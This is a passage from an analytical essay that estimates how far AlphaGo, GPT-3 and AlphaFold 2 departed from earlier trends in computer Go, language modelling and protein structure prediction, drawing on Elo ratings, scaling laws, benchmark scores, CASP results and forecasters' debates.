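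Going from one GPU to two added a surprisingly large 557 points, while going from two to eight added only 152. In the single-GPU setup, both networks had to share the GPU while 40 parallel search processes waited for their results, which may have created a bottleneck that a program designed for one GPU would have avoided.

### How many years early?

How far AlphaGo departed from the earlier trend depends mostly on whether that trend includes the pause from 2012 to 2015. Silver and colleagues list GNU Go, which used the best methods from before 2006, at 5 kyu on KGS. If that was the level of the best programs in 2006, they gained nine ranks by 2012, or 1.5 a year, and then only one more by 2015.

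Silver and colleagues equate one amateur dan rank with about 230 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger player wins 79% of games. The table divides AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone by 230 to convert it to ranks, then divides the result by each yearly rate. It does not subtract elapsed time because DeepMind tested AlphaGo against then-current versions of the other programs.

| AlphaGo version | Lead in points | Lead in ranks | Years early at the 2006–2012 rate | Years early at the 2012–2015 rate |
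|---|---|---|---|---|
| 176 GPUs | 1,211 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 15.8 |
| 8 GPUs | 961 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| 2 GPUs | 809 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 10.6 |
| 1 GPU | 252 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.3 |

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 15.8 years ahead of the slower trend, which passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but only 5.3 years ahead of the faster one, Grace's long-run average of one stone a year. The slower trend is based on a single rank gained over three years, so it is nearly as fragile as the one-year baseline for AlexNet. If programs had gained two ranks in that time, AlphaGo would have been 7.9 years early, below the threshold.

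Measured against the trend up to 2012, AlphaGo was less than half a year ahead. If programs had kept gaining 1.5 ranks a year from 5 dan at the start of 2012, they would have reached the equivalent of 10.6 dan by October 2015. AlphaGo was at about 11.3, which was 5.3 ranks above the 6-dan programs. On this view, progress slowed after 2012 and AlphaGo made up the shortfall in one step.

The conversion into ranks may also exaggerate the jump, although the handicap games support a large one. Under the rules DeepMind used, four handicap stones were worth three free moves, and winning 77% of games is worth almost another rank, so these games put the eight-GPU version about four ranks above Crazy Stone. Human ranks suggest a smaller gap. computer-go.info treats a 1-dan professional as equal to an amateur of 6⅓ dan and each further professional rank as a third of a stone, which puts Fan Hui at 6⅔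 dan. AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against him, which would place it about one rank higher. It would then be 1.7 ranks above the older programs, putting it one year early at the faster rate and five years early at the slower rate.

The version that played Lee was stronger, but there is less evidence of how much stronger. Brundage put Lee's rating at around 3,500. AlphaGo's 4–1 win implies a lead of about 240 points, which would make it about five years early at the faster rate and 23 years early at the slower. Five games are far too few for a reliable estimate, though.

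Results from mid-2016 suggest that AlphaGo's lead over other programs was real. In June, Crazy Stone lost an even game to a 3-dan professional, and Zen beat a 6-dan professional but needed two handicap stones, according to computer-go.info. DeepMind's paper had been available to other programmers for more than four months by then.

### Hardware, data and staff

Brundage's first argument for a smaller jump is that AlphaGo used far more hardware than earlier programs. He found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, while the largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. With one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen. Adding hardware alone took the same program from amateur to professional level. He concludes that comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone combines the record of small teams using small computers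 with that of a large team using a huge one.

Brundage also pointed to people and data. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20, including computer Go specialists, whereas Grace's survey found that individuals, pairs and university groups had written most Go programs. DeepMind also collected a large set of human games, which Brundage thought might have contributed to the result. When Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead developers, announced the Fan Hui result to other Go programmers, one of them commented on the hardware, admiring the "surprising power of the cloud".

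A rough adjustment for hardware removes less than half of the gap. The version that played Fan Hui had about 38 times as many CPUs as Crazy Stone, a little over five doublings. At Grace's 100 points per doubling, Crazy Stone would have gained about 520 points on the same number of CPUs. This estimate is generous, because the gains shrink with each doubling and programs spread over several machines benefit less. About 690 points, or three ranks, would remain. AlphaGo would then have been two years early at the 2006–2012 rate and nine years early at the 2012–2015 rate, short of the ten-year threshold on either trend.

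That calculation leaves out the GPUs, which are difficult to adjust for because the older programs would not have benefited from them. DeepMind tested AlphaGo on one machine with parts of the program switched off. Without its two neural networks, AlphaGo used no GPUs and had a rating of 1,457, well below Crazy Stone's 1,929, even though it had more CPUs. With both networks, its rating was 2,890. AlphaGo used the GPUs only to run the networks, which would have been too slow without them.

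Darkforest's results are also hard to explain mainly by hardware. Its largest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as AlphaGo on one machine, though fewer CPUs, and it reached only 5 dan. Like AlphaGo, it combined a move-predicting network with tree search, but it had no value network. Removing the value network from AlphaGo lowered its rating by 474 points, or about two ranks.

Brundage's comparison with the one-GPU version also has a weakness. With two GPUs, which was not an unusual amount of hardware in 2015, AlphaGo was 809 points above Crazy Stone (see the hardware table). An adjustment that depends so much on one extra graphics card is not a reliable measure of algorithmic progress. Brundage also writes that AlphaGo beat all existing programs even without tree search, but he seems to be referring to a test that removed the rollouts and kept the search. Without any search, AlphaGo's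 rating was 1,517.

Data and staff are harder to assess. Clark and Storkey, and Maddison and colleagues, had also trained on records of expert games, so AlphaGo was not unusual in having access to them. Team size may well have mattered more, but its effect in Elo points is unknown.

### Forecasts and the decade in the paper

The belief that AlphaGo arrived ten years early comes largely from one phrase. Silver and colleagues write that a win over a professional was "previously believed to be at least a decade away", citing an article on game-playing programs from 2000, a survey of computer Go from 2002 and a *Wired* article from 2014. The phrase describes what people believed, and the paper contains no measurement of the past trend. If the sources from 2000 and 2002 did contain that forecast, it was correct, because the win came in 2015.

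On the day of the announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, wrote that AlphaGo had come at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, and he credited the claim to the paper. He saw a neural network's unusually fast progress at Go as a warning sign, because it suggested that human intelligence might depend on fairly simple general methods that AI was starting to find. The paper doesn't support his claim about the trend, which would hold at the 2012–2015 rate of progress but not at the 2006–2012 rate.

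Only the *Wired* article supports the idea that people in 2014 expected a long wait. In it, Coulom guessed that a program would win without a handicap in maybe ten years, though he said he did not like making predictions. If the test is a win over Lee, he was about eight years too pessimistic. His view is worth taking seriously because he had invented the leading method, written one of the two best programs, and just seen two years of slow progress.

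Other forecasts were much closer. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the existing trend and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Yamashita was partly lucky, because progress slowed soon after his forecast and AlphaGo then brought it back to roughly the trend he had projected. A new extrapolation in early 2015 would have given a later date.

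Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Brundage also cites another specialist, who said that experts on AI in games generally agreed at a meeting around the same time that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. DeepMind was already making such an effort.

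Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, asked whether an AI would beat a top player in 2016. The median answer was about 30% before the Fan Hui news and 90% afterwards. Shortly before the match with Lee, forecasters gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of winning. The 30% forecast is weak evidence of foresight, because DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened.

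The published ratings were also somewhat useful for forecasting the Lee match. Brundage extrapolated the relation between GPUs and Elo rating to about five minutes of thinking time per move and got a rating roughly equal to Lee's. He also expected DeepMind to improve the program, and thought AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning.

Even steady progress would have surprised people who began watching when programs first challenged professionals. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. They spent nearly all of that time in the amateur ranks. On computer-go.info's scale, the whole professional range covers less than three stones, so a program gaining one stone a year would cross it in under three years.

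### AlphaGo Zero and KataGo

Brundage had written that the importance of the human game records would remain unclear until DeepMind trained a program entirely through self-play. DeepMind announced such a program, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how it learned solely by reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to a reward, in this case winning. Goodhill (2017) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to none while using less computing power. It later won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017.

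Human games were therefore unnecessary by 2017, at least with the newer training method. The result is less informative about compute, because a company with many chips can do a great deal of calculation in three days.

KataGo, a program from 2019, gives a better idea of how far training requirements fell. Starting from random play, it trained on about 30 GPUs for a week, or some 210 GPU-days. On a strong home computer it then played at a level that was probably professional and possibly slightly superhuman. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo's networks on 50 GPUs for about 29 days in all, or 1,450 GPU-days, not counting the generation of self-play games. That is about seven times as many GPU-days, but GPUs became much faster between 2015 and 2019, so the reduction in actual calculation was smaller and may have been zero. KataGo showed that a small project could reach this level without human games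 less than four years after the Fan Hui match.

Some of KataGo's efficiency gains came from older computer Go ideas that its developer revived, so AlphaGo may have used more compute than it needed. DeepMind's own tests also suggest this for the policy network. A version with a third fewer filters was slightly less accurate but ran faster, and AlphaGo won 53% of games with it against the match version.

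More compute still made the later programs stronger. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a public reimplementation of DeepMind's method, found that doubling the search per move added about 200 Elo points even to its final network. In 2015, increasing AlphaGo's hardware from eight GPUs to 176 had added 250 points in total. The networks had already brought AlphaGo up to Fan Hui's level on one machine, and the extra GPUs gave it a clear advantage over him.

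## GPT-3 and few-shot learning, 2020

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues. When OpenAI described it in May 2020, a formula for how language models improve with size had been public for four months. No similar formula preceded AlexNet or AlphaGo, so GPT-3 can be compared with a forecast as well as with past results.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The usual measure of its accuracy is the loss on text that it has not seen, and perplexity expresses the same quantity in another way:

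> loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)
>
> perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gave the right token a probability of one quarter, its loss would be 1.39 and its perplexity 4. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower values are better for both measures.

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Few-shot learning leaves the model unchanged and puts a handful of examples in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue:

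> bread → pain
>
> water → eau
>
> cheese →

A model that continues with "fromage" has picked up the task from two examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 with as many examples as fit in the prompt (few-shot, typically 10 to 100), with one example (one-shot) and with only an instruction (zero-shot).

### Size and training compute

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's design is almost the same as that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, compared with 570 for GPT-3, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

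| Model | Date | Parameters, billions | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large (Google) | October 2018 | 0.36 | 5.3 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 1.5 | – |
| T5-11B (Google) | October 2019 | 11 | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | February 2020 | 17 | – |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

The compute figures come from Brown and colleagues, who give none for GPT-2 or Turing-NLG.

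GPT-3 was about half a year ahead of the trend in model size. The largest models of its kind had grown from 0.1 billion parameters in June 2018 to 17 billion in February 2020, when Turing-NLG was released, a 170-fold increase in 20 months. At that pace, the tenfold increase from Turing-NLG to GPT-3 would have taken nine months, but it took three and a half.

GPT-3's compute was almost exactly on trend. T5-11B used 62 times as much compute as BERT-Large, which was a year older. GPT-3 used 9.5 times as much as T5-11B and came seven months later. At the earlier pace, that increase would have taken six and a half months. But this baseline is very short, and the pace could not last. Chips do not become 62 times faster in a year, so most of the growth must have come from developers using more of them for longer. GPT-3's compute would look early against a longer baseline with slower growth.

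### Prediction error

The formula published before GPT-3 comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many transformers, the type of network used in all the models above, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell very regularly as compute increased:

> loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050

C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The relation is a power law, so every doubling of compute lowers the loss by the same proportion, in this case 3.4%. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives this prediction:

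> 3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ 3,640 ≈ 85,000
>
> 85,000^0.050 ≈ 1.76

A loss of 1.76 corresponds to a perplexity of 5.8. The prediction is approximate, because GPT-3 was trained on a different mixture of text and the formula assumes that compute is divided optimally between model size and data. Another formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives a loss of 1.60. It uses only the number of parameters and assumes that training continues until the loss stops falling.

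Brown and colleagues found that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude with "only small deviations from the predicted curve". GPT-3's loss was therefore on trend for its compute. Anyone who had known in January 2020 how much compute OpenAI would use could have predicted it fairly well.

GPT-3's compute would have been harder to predict from the same paper. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their formulas eventually contradict each other, because the loss predicted from compute falls below what the amount of training text should allow. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, within a factor of ten either way, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, training GPT-3 had taken more than a third of that compute.

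A small improvement in loss can also matter more than it looks. Language is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore writes the scaling law as a floor plus a part that shrinks with scale. Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 1.76 for GPT-3, only 12% below the 2.01 it gives for the compute used on the second-largest model in the GPT-3 paper. But if the floor were 1.7, their rough guess, the avoidable part of the loss would have fallen by four-fifths. With a floor of 1.5, it would have fallen by about half.

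GPT-3 was somewhat early when measured against time alone. Its perplexity was 20.5 on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text that predates the modern internet, compared with 35.8 for GPT-2. (These figures can't be compared with the 5.8 above, because the text is different and perplexity depends on how a test divides text into units.) Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, plotted a longer record of Penn Treebank scores and estimated that ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's level one or two years later. He called this a discontinuity, but not a very shocking one.

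### Scores on established tests

GPT-3 beat the best earlier systems on a few tests and was far behind them on others. The scores in the table are percentages, except those for CoQA, which measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

| Test | Task | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
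| TriviaQA | Answer factual questions | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA | Answer questions in a conversation about a text | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the best ending | 78.9 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language-understanding tasks | – | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| RACE-h | Answer high-school reading questions | 45.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

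The TriviaQA result is impressive because the earlier system had been fine-tuned on the task and could look up answers in 21 million documents. On SuperGLUE, however, GPT-3 scored 17 points below the record, so a graph of the best scores over time would leave it out and could not show GPT-3 as a break.

GPT-3 looks much more unusual when compared with earlier systems that were not fine-tuned. GPT-2 scored about 55 on CoQA and 4% on Natural Questions. But AI Impacts would exclude this comparison because GPT-2 is the only earlier system in it.

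Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models on the same number of tokens, the smallest with 125 million parameters, so their paper shows how scores change with size. Average accuracy over 42 tests rose steadily with size. It rose faster with few-shot prompts than with zero-shot ones, so larger models benefited more from the examples. They warn against treating this average as a rigorous benchmark, but several of the individual tests showed the same pattern. The TriviaQA score grew smoothly with size, and the SuperGLUE score rose with both size and the number of examples. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat a BERT-Large model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples in all.

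LAMBADA scores allow a rough estimate of how far GPT-3 exceeded the trend. The two best earlier systems, with 8 and 17 billion parameters, differed by only 1.5 points. Critics whom Brown and colleagues cite took this as evidence that adding orders of magnitude more hardware and data was not the way forward. If each further doubling of parameters had added another 1.5 points, a model of GPT-3's size would have scored 73%. GPT-3 scored three points higher than that zero-shot and 13 points higher few-shot.

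Model size was doubling about 4.4 times a year before GPT-3. At that pace, the zero-shot score came about one year early and the few-shot score two and a half years early. The estimate depends on the gap between just two systems, but it is close to Barnett's figure for perplexity.

Much of the few-shot gain on LAMBADA came from making the task clearer. The missing text is always a single word, which a model can infer from a set of fill-in-the-blank examples but not from an ordinary prompt. With such examples, even a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters beat the earlier record, set by the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. But the examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%, so the format helped only models large enough to use it.

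A bug had left some of the test questions in GPT-3's training text. This seems to have had little effect on LAMBADA, where the model scored 86.0% on the questions with no detected overlap and 86.4% on the full set.

### Abrupt gains with size

Arithmetic improved much more suddenly than the average. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, could add and subtract two-digit numbers about half the time. On every harder type of problem, it was right less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 scored as follows with few-shot prompts:

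| Problem | GPT-3, % correct |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2 |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26 |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10 |

GPT-3 probably did not memorise its answers to the three-digit arithmetic problems. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for these problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's errors often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

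The jump is partly a result of which model sizes OpenAI trained. Each of the seven smaller models is roughly two or three times the size of the one before, but GPT-3 is almost 14 times the size of the largest of them. At the usual spacing, there would have been two more models in the gap. Accuracy on three-digit addition could have risen steadily, by nearly 20 points with each doubling in model size, and the graph would look the same.

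The scoring also exaggerates the jump, because an answer counts only if every digit is right. If each digit of a three-digit answer is right or wrong independently, getting 10% of whole answers right requires 46% accuracy per digit, and getting 80% right requires 93%. Accuracy per digit would only have doubled while the score rose eightfold. Researchers still disagree about how much such scoring accounts for abilities that seem to appear abruptly with scale.

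Scores on a few language tasks also rose only at the largest model size. On ANLI, a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller models scored about 33%, no better than guessing. GPT-3 scored 40% on the hardest round, closing almost half the gap between chance and the best earlier system.

The clearest case appeared a few months later. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced a test now known as MMLU. It has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, so guessing gives 25%. Three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, and the full model scored 43.9%. (Hendrycks and colleagues label the smaller models as having 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters.)

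Few-shot prompts may have hidden some of what the smaller models had learned. UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned on other sets of questions, scored 29.3% with only 60 million parameters and 48.9% with 11 billion, better than GPT-3. MMLU also requires the model to give the letter of the right option, so a model may have some of the necessary knowledge and still fail because it can't connect an answer to its letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found the same pattern in Chinchilla, a later family of models from DeepMind. Only the version with 70 billion parameters did well on the standard test, while those with 1 and 7 billion did badly.

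The size at which models begin to do well also depends on how they were trained. *UL2* (2022) reports a zero-shot score of 39.2% for a model with 20 billion parameters, slightly above the 37.7% that GPT-3 achieved with almost nine times as many.

It is also unclear which ability appeared in GPT-3. Its MMLU scores ranged from 26% in college chemistry to 69% in US foreign policy, and nine of its ten worst subjects were scientific or mathematical subjects that emphasise calculation. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) argues that the single overall score may combine separate abilities, such as recalling facts and reasoning. MMLU shows an abrupt change with model size, but it can't show how many years early the change came, because the test did not exist before GPT-3.

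Convincing prose, which probably impressed the public most, improved more gradually. Brown and colleagues had roughly 80 people per model judge whether short news articles were written by a person or by the model. Participants were right 76% of the time for the smallest model, 62% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 55% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 52% for GPT-3, barely better than chance.

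### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2021, Barnett's estimate became part of an online debate about how suddenly AI advances. He argued only that someone in 2018 who extended past trends would have expected a model with GPT-3's perplexity around the time GPT-3 appeared, or a year or two later.

Gwern Branwen, a writer who had long argued that larger neural networks would keep improving, replied that this was a precise answer to the wrong question, because nobody could have told from a perplexity score when a model would start to learn from examples, solve a given test or become useful enough to sell. In his view, perplexity is a smooth average that hides abrupt gains in individual abilities.

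Branwen also objected to treating a continued trend as unremarkable. A trend continues only if somebody finds the next improvement, and many people had expected that making models larger would stop improving them. He thought GPT-3 was important because it proved them wrong. The critics' comment on LAMBADA supports him, as it shows that some researchers expected diminishing returns only months before GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* also supports him, as it reports that participants in a discussion of GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data.

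Barnett answered that people who extrapolate trends expect them to continue, so a continued trend is hardly evidence against their method. He also found it suspicious that the supposed jumps were always in things that were hard to measure. He cited a study of a Google chatbot in which people's ratings of its replies improved almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. He accepted that some abilities, possibly including arithmetic, did jump, but he expected these to be rarer than abilities that improve smoothly.

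GPT-3's test scores partly support both of them. Scores on most of the established tests improved steadily with model size, as Barnett would expect. But arithmetic and MMLU scores still jumped, even though both are easy to measure, so the jumps are not simply a product of vague impressions. A single overall measure of progress would not have shown these jumps.

One participant in the debate noted that GPT-3 could be sold as a service, unlike GPT-2, and that nobody knew beforehand what perplexity a model would need for that. Barnett replied that every new product goes from no revenue to some revenue at some point. The commercial threshold did matter later, since ChatGPT came from the same family of models, but the size of such a step depends on sales as well as on the technology.

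Yudkowsky had cited GPT-3 as an example of the kind of advance that catches believers in gradual progress unprepared. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, said that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. He thought that pessimists had used weak arguments to predict the end of the scaling trend. Yudkowsky objected that it means little to say afterwards that one was not surprised. He instead gave some credit to Dario Amodei, a co-author of both the scaling-law paper and the GPT-3 paper, for having predicted this kind of progress.

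### Forecasts

No participant in the debate could name anyone who had predicted GPT-3's particular few-shot abilities. Branwen asked for a forecast from 2018 that few-shot learning would appear at roughly the size where it did, and Barnett said he had none. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible, more generally, that learning from a prompt would improve strongly with scale, because it draws on many skills and larger models had lower losses. They published this hypothesis only with the results, but OpenAI's decision to pay for the training suggests that some people there expected a substantial improvement.

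Kaplan and colleagues came close to saying in January 2020 that a model's abilities could not be predicted from its loss. They wrote that smooth improvements in loss might hide apparent qualitative changes in capability, and that researchers still needed to find out whether a lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks.

Public forecasts covered only parts of the question. Metaculus forecasters expected more progress on Penn Treebank in 2019 than occurred, although most of the error came from how the forecasting question was worded. They anticipated a large increase in model size in early 2020. These forecasts suggest that the growth in scale was no great surprise to people who followed the field, but they don't show whether those people expected its effects.

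To show how hard it is to rule out an ability even two years ahead, Yudkowsky recalled asking a group of prominent AI researchers for the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only one answered, naming Winograd schemas, which require working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The forecast was right, but according to Yudkowsky, AI solved them the year after the two years were up. By 2020 a fine-tuned system had scored 90.1% on the original set, and GPT-3 scored 88.3% with no examples.

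Forecasters still underestimated progress after GPT-3. A 2021 forecast put the best MMLU score in June 2023 at 63.4%. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, 15 months before that date. Chinchilla beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, by 7.6 points despite being much smaller, so forecasters who considered only model size would have missed the reason for the gain.

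Recent research still explains loss better than it explains abilities, though *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it remains unclear why loss follows a power law. Ho and colleagues' S-shaped curve from 2025 offers a way to connect steady gains in capability with sudden gains on a benchmark. But a forecaster can tell where such a curve will rise only once some models score clearly above chance. The three smaller models' MMLU results, all between 24.9% and 26.0%, would have given no indication that the next model would reach 43.9%.

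## AlphaFold 2 and protein structure prediction, 2020

Protein structure prediction, like computer Go, had a long public record before DeepMind entered the field. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 common types. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do in a cell. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids (the sequence) cheaply, but finding the shape takes slow, expensive experiments. For about half a century, researchers have tried to compute the shape from the sequence instead.

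AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape of a single protein chain, which is only part of the protein folding problem. It does not address how the chain folds into that shape or how several chains fit together.

### The contest and its score

A contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested such predictions every two years since 1994. The organisers look for proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out, or soon will, and release only the sequences. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes the 14th round, held in 2020. Research groups typically had three weeks to return a prediction, and automatic servers had 72 hours. The 97 groups made their predictions while the experimental structures were still secret, and independent assessors then compared the two.

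The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. To calculate it, the assessors lay the predicted backbone over the experimental one and measure how far each amino acid is from its correct position. They measure in ångströms, which are ten-billionths of a metre, and average four percentages:

> GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. If 40% are within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all within 8, the score is 75.

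In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi, who works on structure prediction and competed in the 2018 round, gives a rough guide to the scale. A random prediction scores about 20, one with roughly the right overall shape about 50, and one with an accurate overall shape usually around 70. Predictions that score above 90 also get the small details right, and the organisers treat them as competitive with experiment because experimental structures contain errors too.

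Some targets are much easier than others. Proteins that share an ancestor usually keep a similar shape even after their sequences have diverged, so if a laboratory has already solved the shape of a relative, a program can use it as a template. Free-modelling targets have no detectable relative of known shape, which makes them a better test of whether a program can predict a shape without a template.

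### The record from 1994 to 2020

The longest series, which covers all targets together, comes from Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. The best median score rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 by 2002, then stagnated.

A chart in AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) shows the best team's median score in free modelling from 2006 to 2020. The three scores in the table come from AIhub's *alphafold advances protein folding research* (2020). The descriptions of earlier rounds come from AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), which uses mean scores rather than medians.

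| Round | Year | Best team on free-modelling targets |
|---|---|---|
| CASP7 to CASP10 | 2006–2012 | Nearly flat |
| CASP11 | 2014 | Slight improvement |
| CASP12 | 2016 | Around 40 |
| CASP13 | 2018 | Just under 60 (AlphaFold 1) |
| CASP14 | 2020 | 87.0 (AlphaFold 2) |

Scores from different rounds are not strictly comparable, because every round has new targets. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* describes how the assessors split large proteins into sections for scoring, based partly on how well the programs did. As programs improve, the sections may become larger and harder. Targets had also grown since 2014, and the organisers rated the 2020 targets as harder than those of the previous few rounds. Changes in the test are therefore more likely to have hidden progress than exaggerated it.

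### How many years early?

Whether AlphaFold 2 broke the past trend depends almost entirely on which part of this record counts as that trend. The table uses 59 as the 2018 score, which makes the gain from 2018 to 2020 28 points.

| Past trend | Points a year | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | 9.5 | 28 ÷ 9.5 − 2 = 0.9 |
| 2012–2016, estimated | 5.3 | 28 ÷ 5.3 − 2 = 3.3 |
| Flat decade, if scores rose 5 points in ten years | 0.5 | 28 ÷ 0.5 − 2 = 54 |
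| Flat decade, if scores did not rise at all | 0 | Undefined |

The first row uses the gain from 2016 to 2018 as the field's normal pace. That gain includes AlphaFold 1, so the row partly compares DeepMind's second entry with its first. AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold 1 had made about 1.8 times the average progress per round since 2012. The second row uses this earlier pace, calculated by dividing the 19-point gain of 2018 by 1.8. The result is rough because AlQuraishi measured means.

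AlphaFold 1 also raised the starting point for 2020. The second-best group of 2018 improved by almost exactly the average amount. If DeepMind had not competed in 2018, the best score that year might have been about 51, and AlphaFold 2 would then have been almost five years ahead of the 2012–2016 pace.

The last two rows are based on the assumption that the trend had not changed after 2012. That was a poor assumption by 2018, because scores had risen sharply for two rounds in a row. Applying AI Impacts' two-point rule would also support using the recent pace. The figure of 54 years mainly reflects how slow progress had once been, which is a common problem with flat baselines.

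The overall median looks more like a large break. It rose by 13 points from 1994 to 2002, or 1.6 a year. At that pace, rising from about 60 in 2016 to AlphaFold 2's 92.4 would have taken 20 years. It took four, so the result came 16 years early even at the pace of the contest's better years. The 16-year figure counts AlphaFold 1's gains as AlphaFold 2's, however, and ignores the faster progress on hard targets after 2012.

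The scale also matters. AlexNet's error rate had to be expressed on three scales, and the same can be done with 100 minus a free-modelling score.

| Scale | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDT_TS | 40 | 59 | 87 | 0.9 |
| Halvings of the shortfall since 2016 | 0 | 0.55 | 2.21 | 4.0 |
| 100 ÷ shortfall | 1.67 | 2.44 | 7.69 | 11.6 |

The last figure passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it depends on where the scale ends. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider a score of 100 highly unlikely because of experimental error. If the real ceiling is 95, the last row gives 18 years instead of 11.6, while the plain GDT_TS figure stays the same. Because the result is so sensitive to the assumed ceiling, it is weak evidence for a break of more than ten years. The evidence better supports a change in the free modelling trend between 2014 and 2016, with AlphaFold 2 then coming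 one to five years ahead of the new, faster trend.

### AlphaFold 2 and the other groups

AlphaFold 2's lead over its rivals is much clearer. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, report a median score of 92.4 across 92 domains, the compact sections of proteins that CASP scores separately. Fifty-eight domains scored above 90 and only five scored 70 or less.

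The assessors ranked groups by their summed z-scores. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a group's result on a target exceeds the average for all groups. AlphaFold 2's total was 244.0, and the next group's was 90.8. AlphaFold 2 was about 2.7 standard deviations above average on a typical domain. Because z-scores compare groups only within the same year, they measure AlphaFold 2's lead over the other groups but not how far it departed from the trend.

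By AlQuraishi's count, AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, while AlphaFold 1 had done so for about a third of targets in 2018. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only four targets on which another group had a higher GDT_TS. AlQuraishi also writes that AlphaFold 2 made 93 predictions, which suggests that it skipped four of his 97 targets and lost on five, close to the other count of four.

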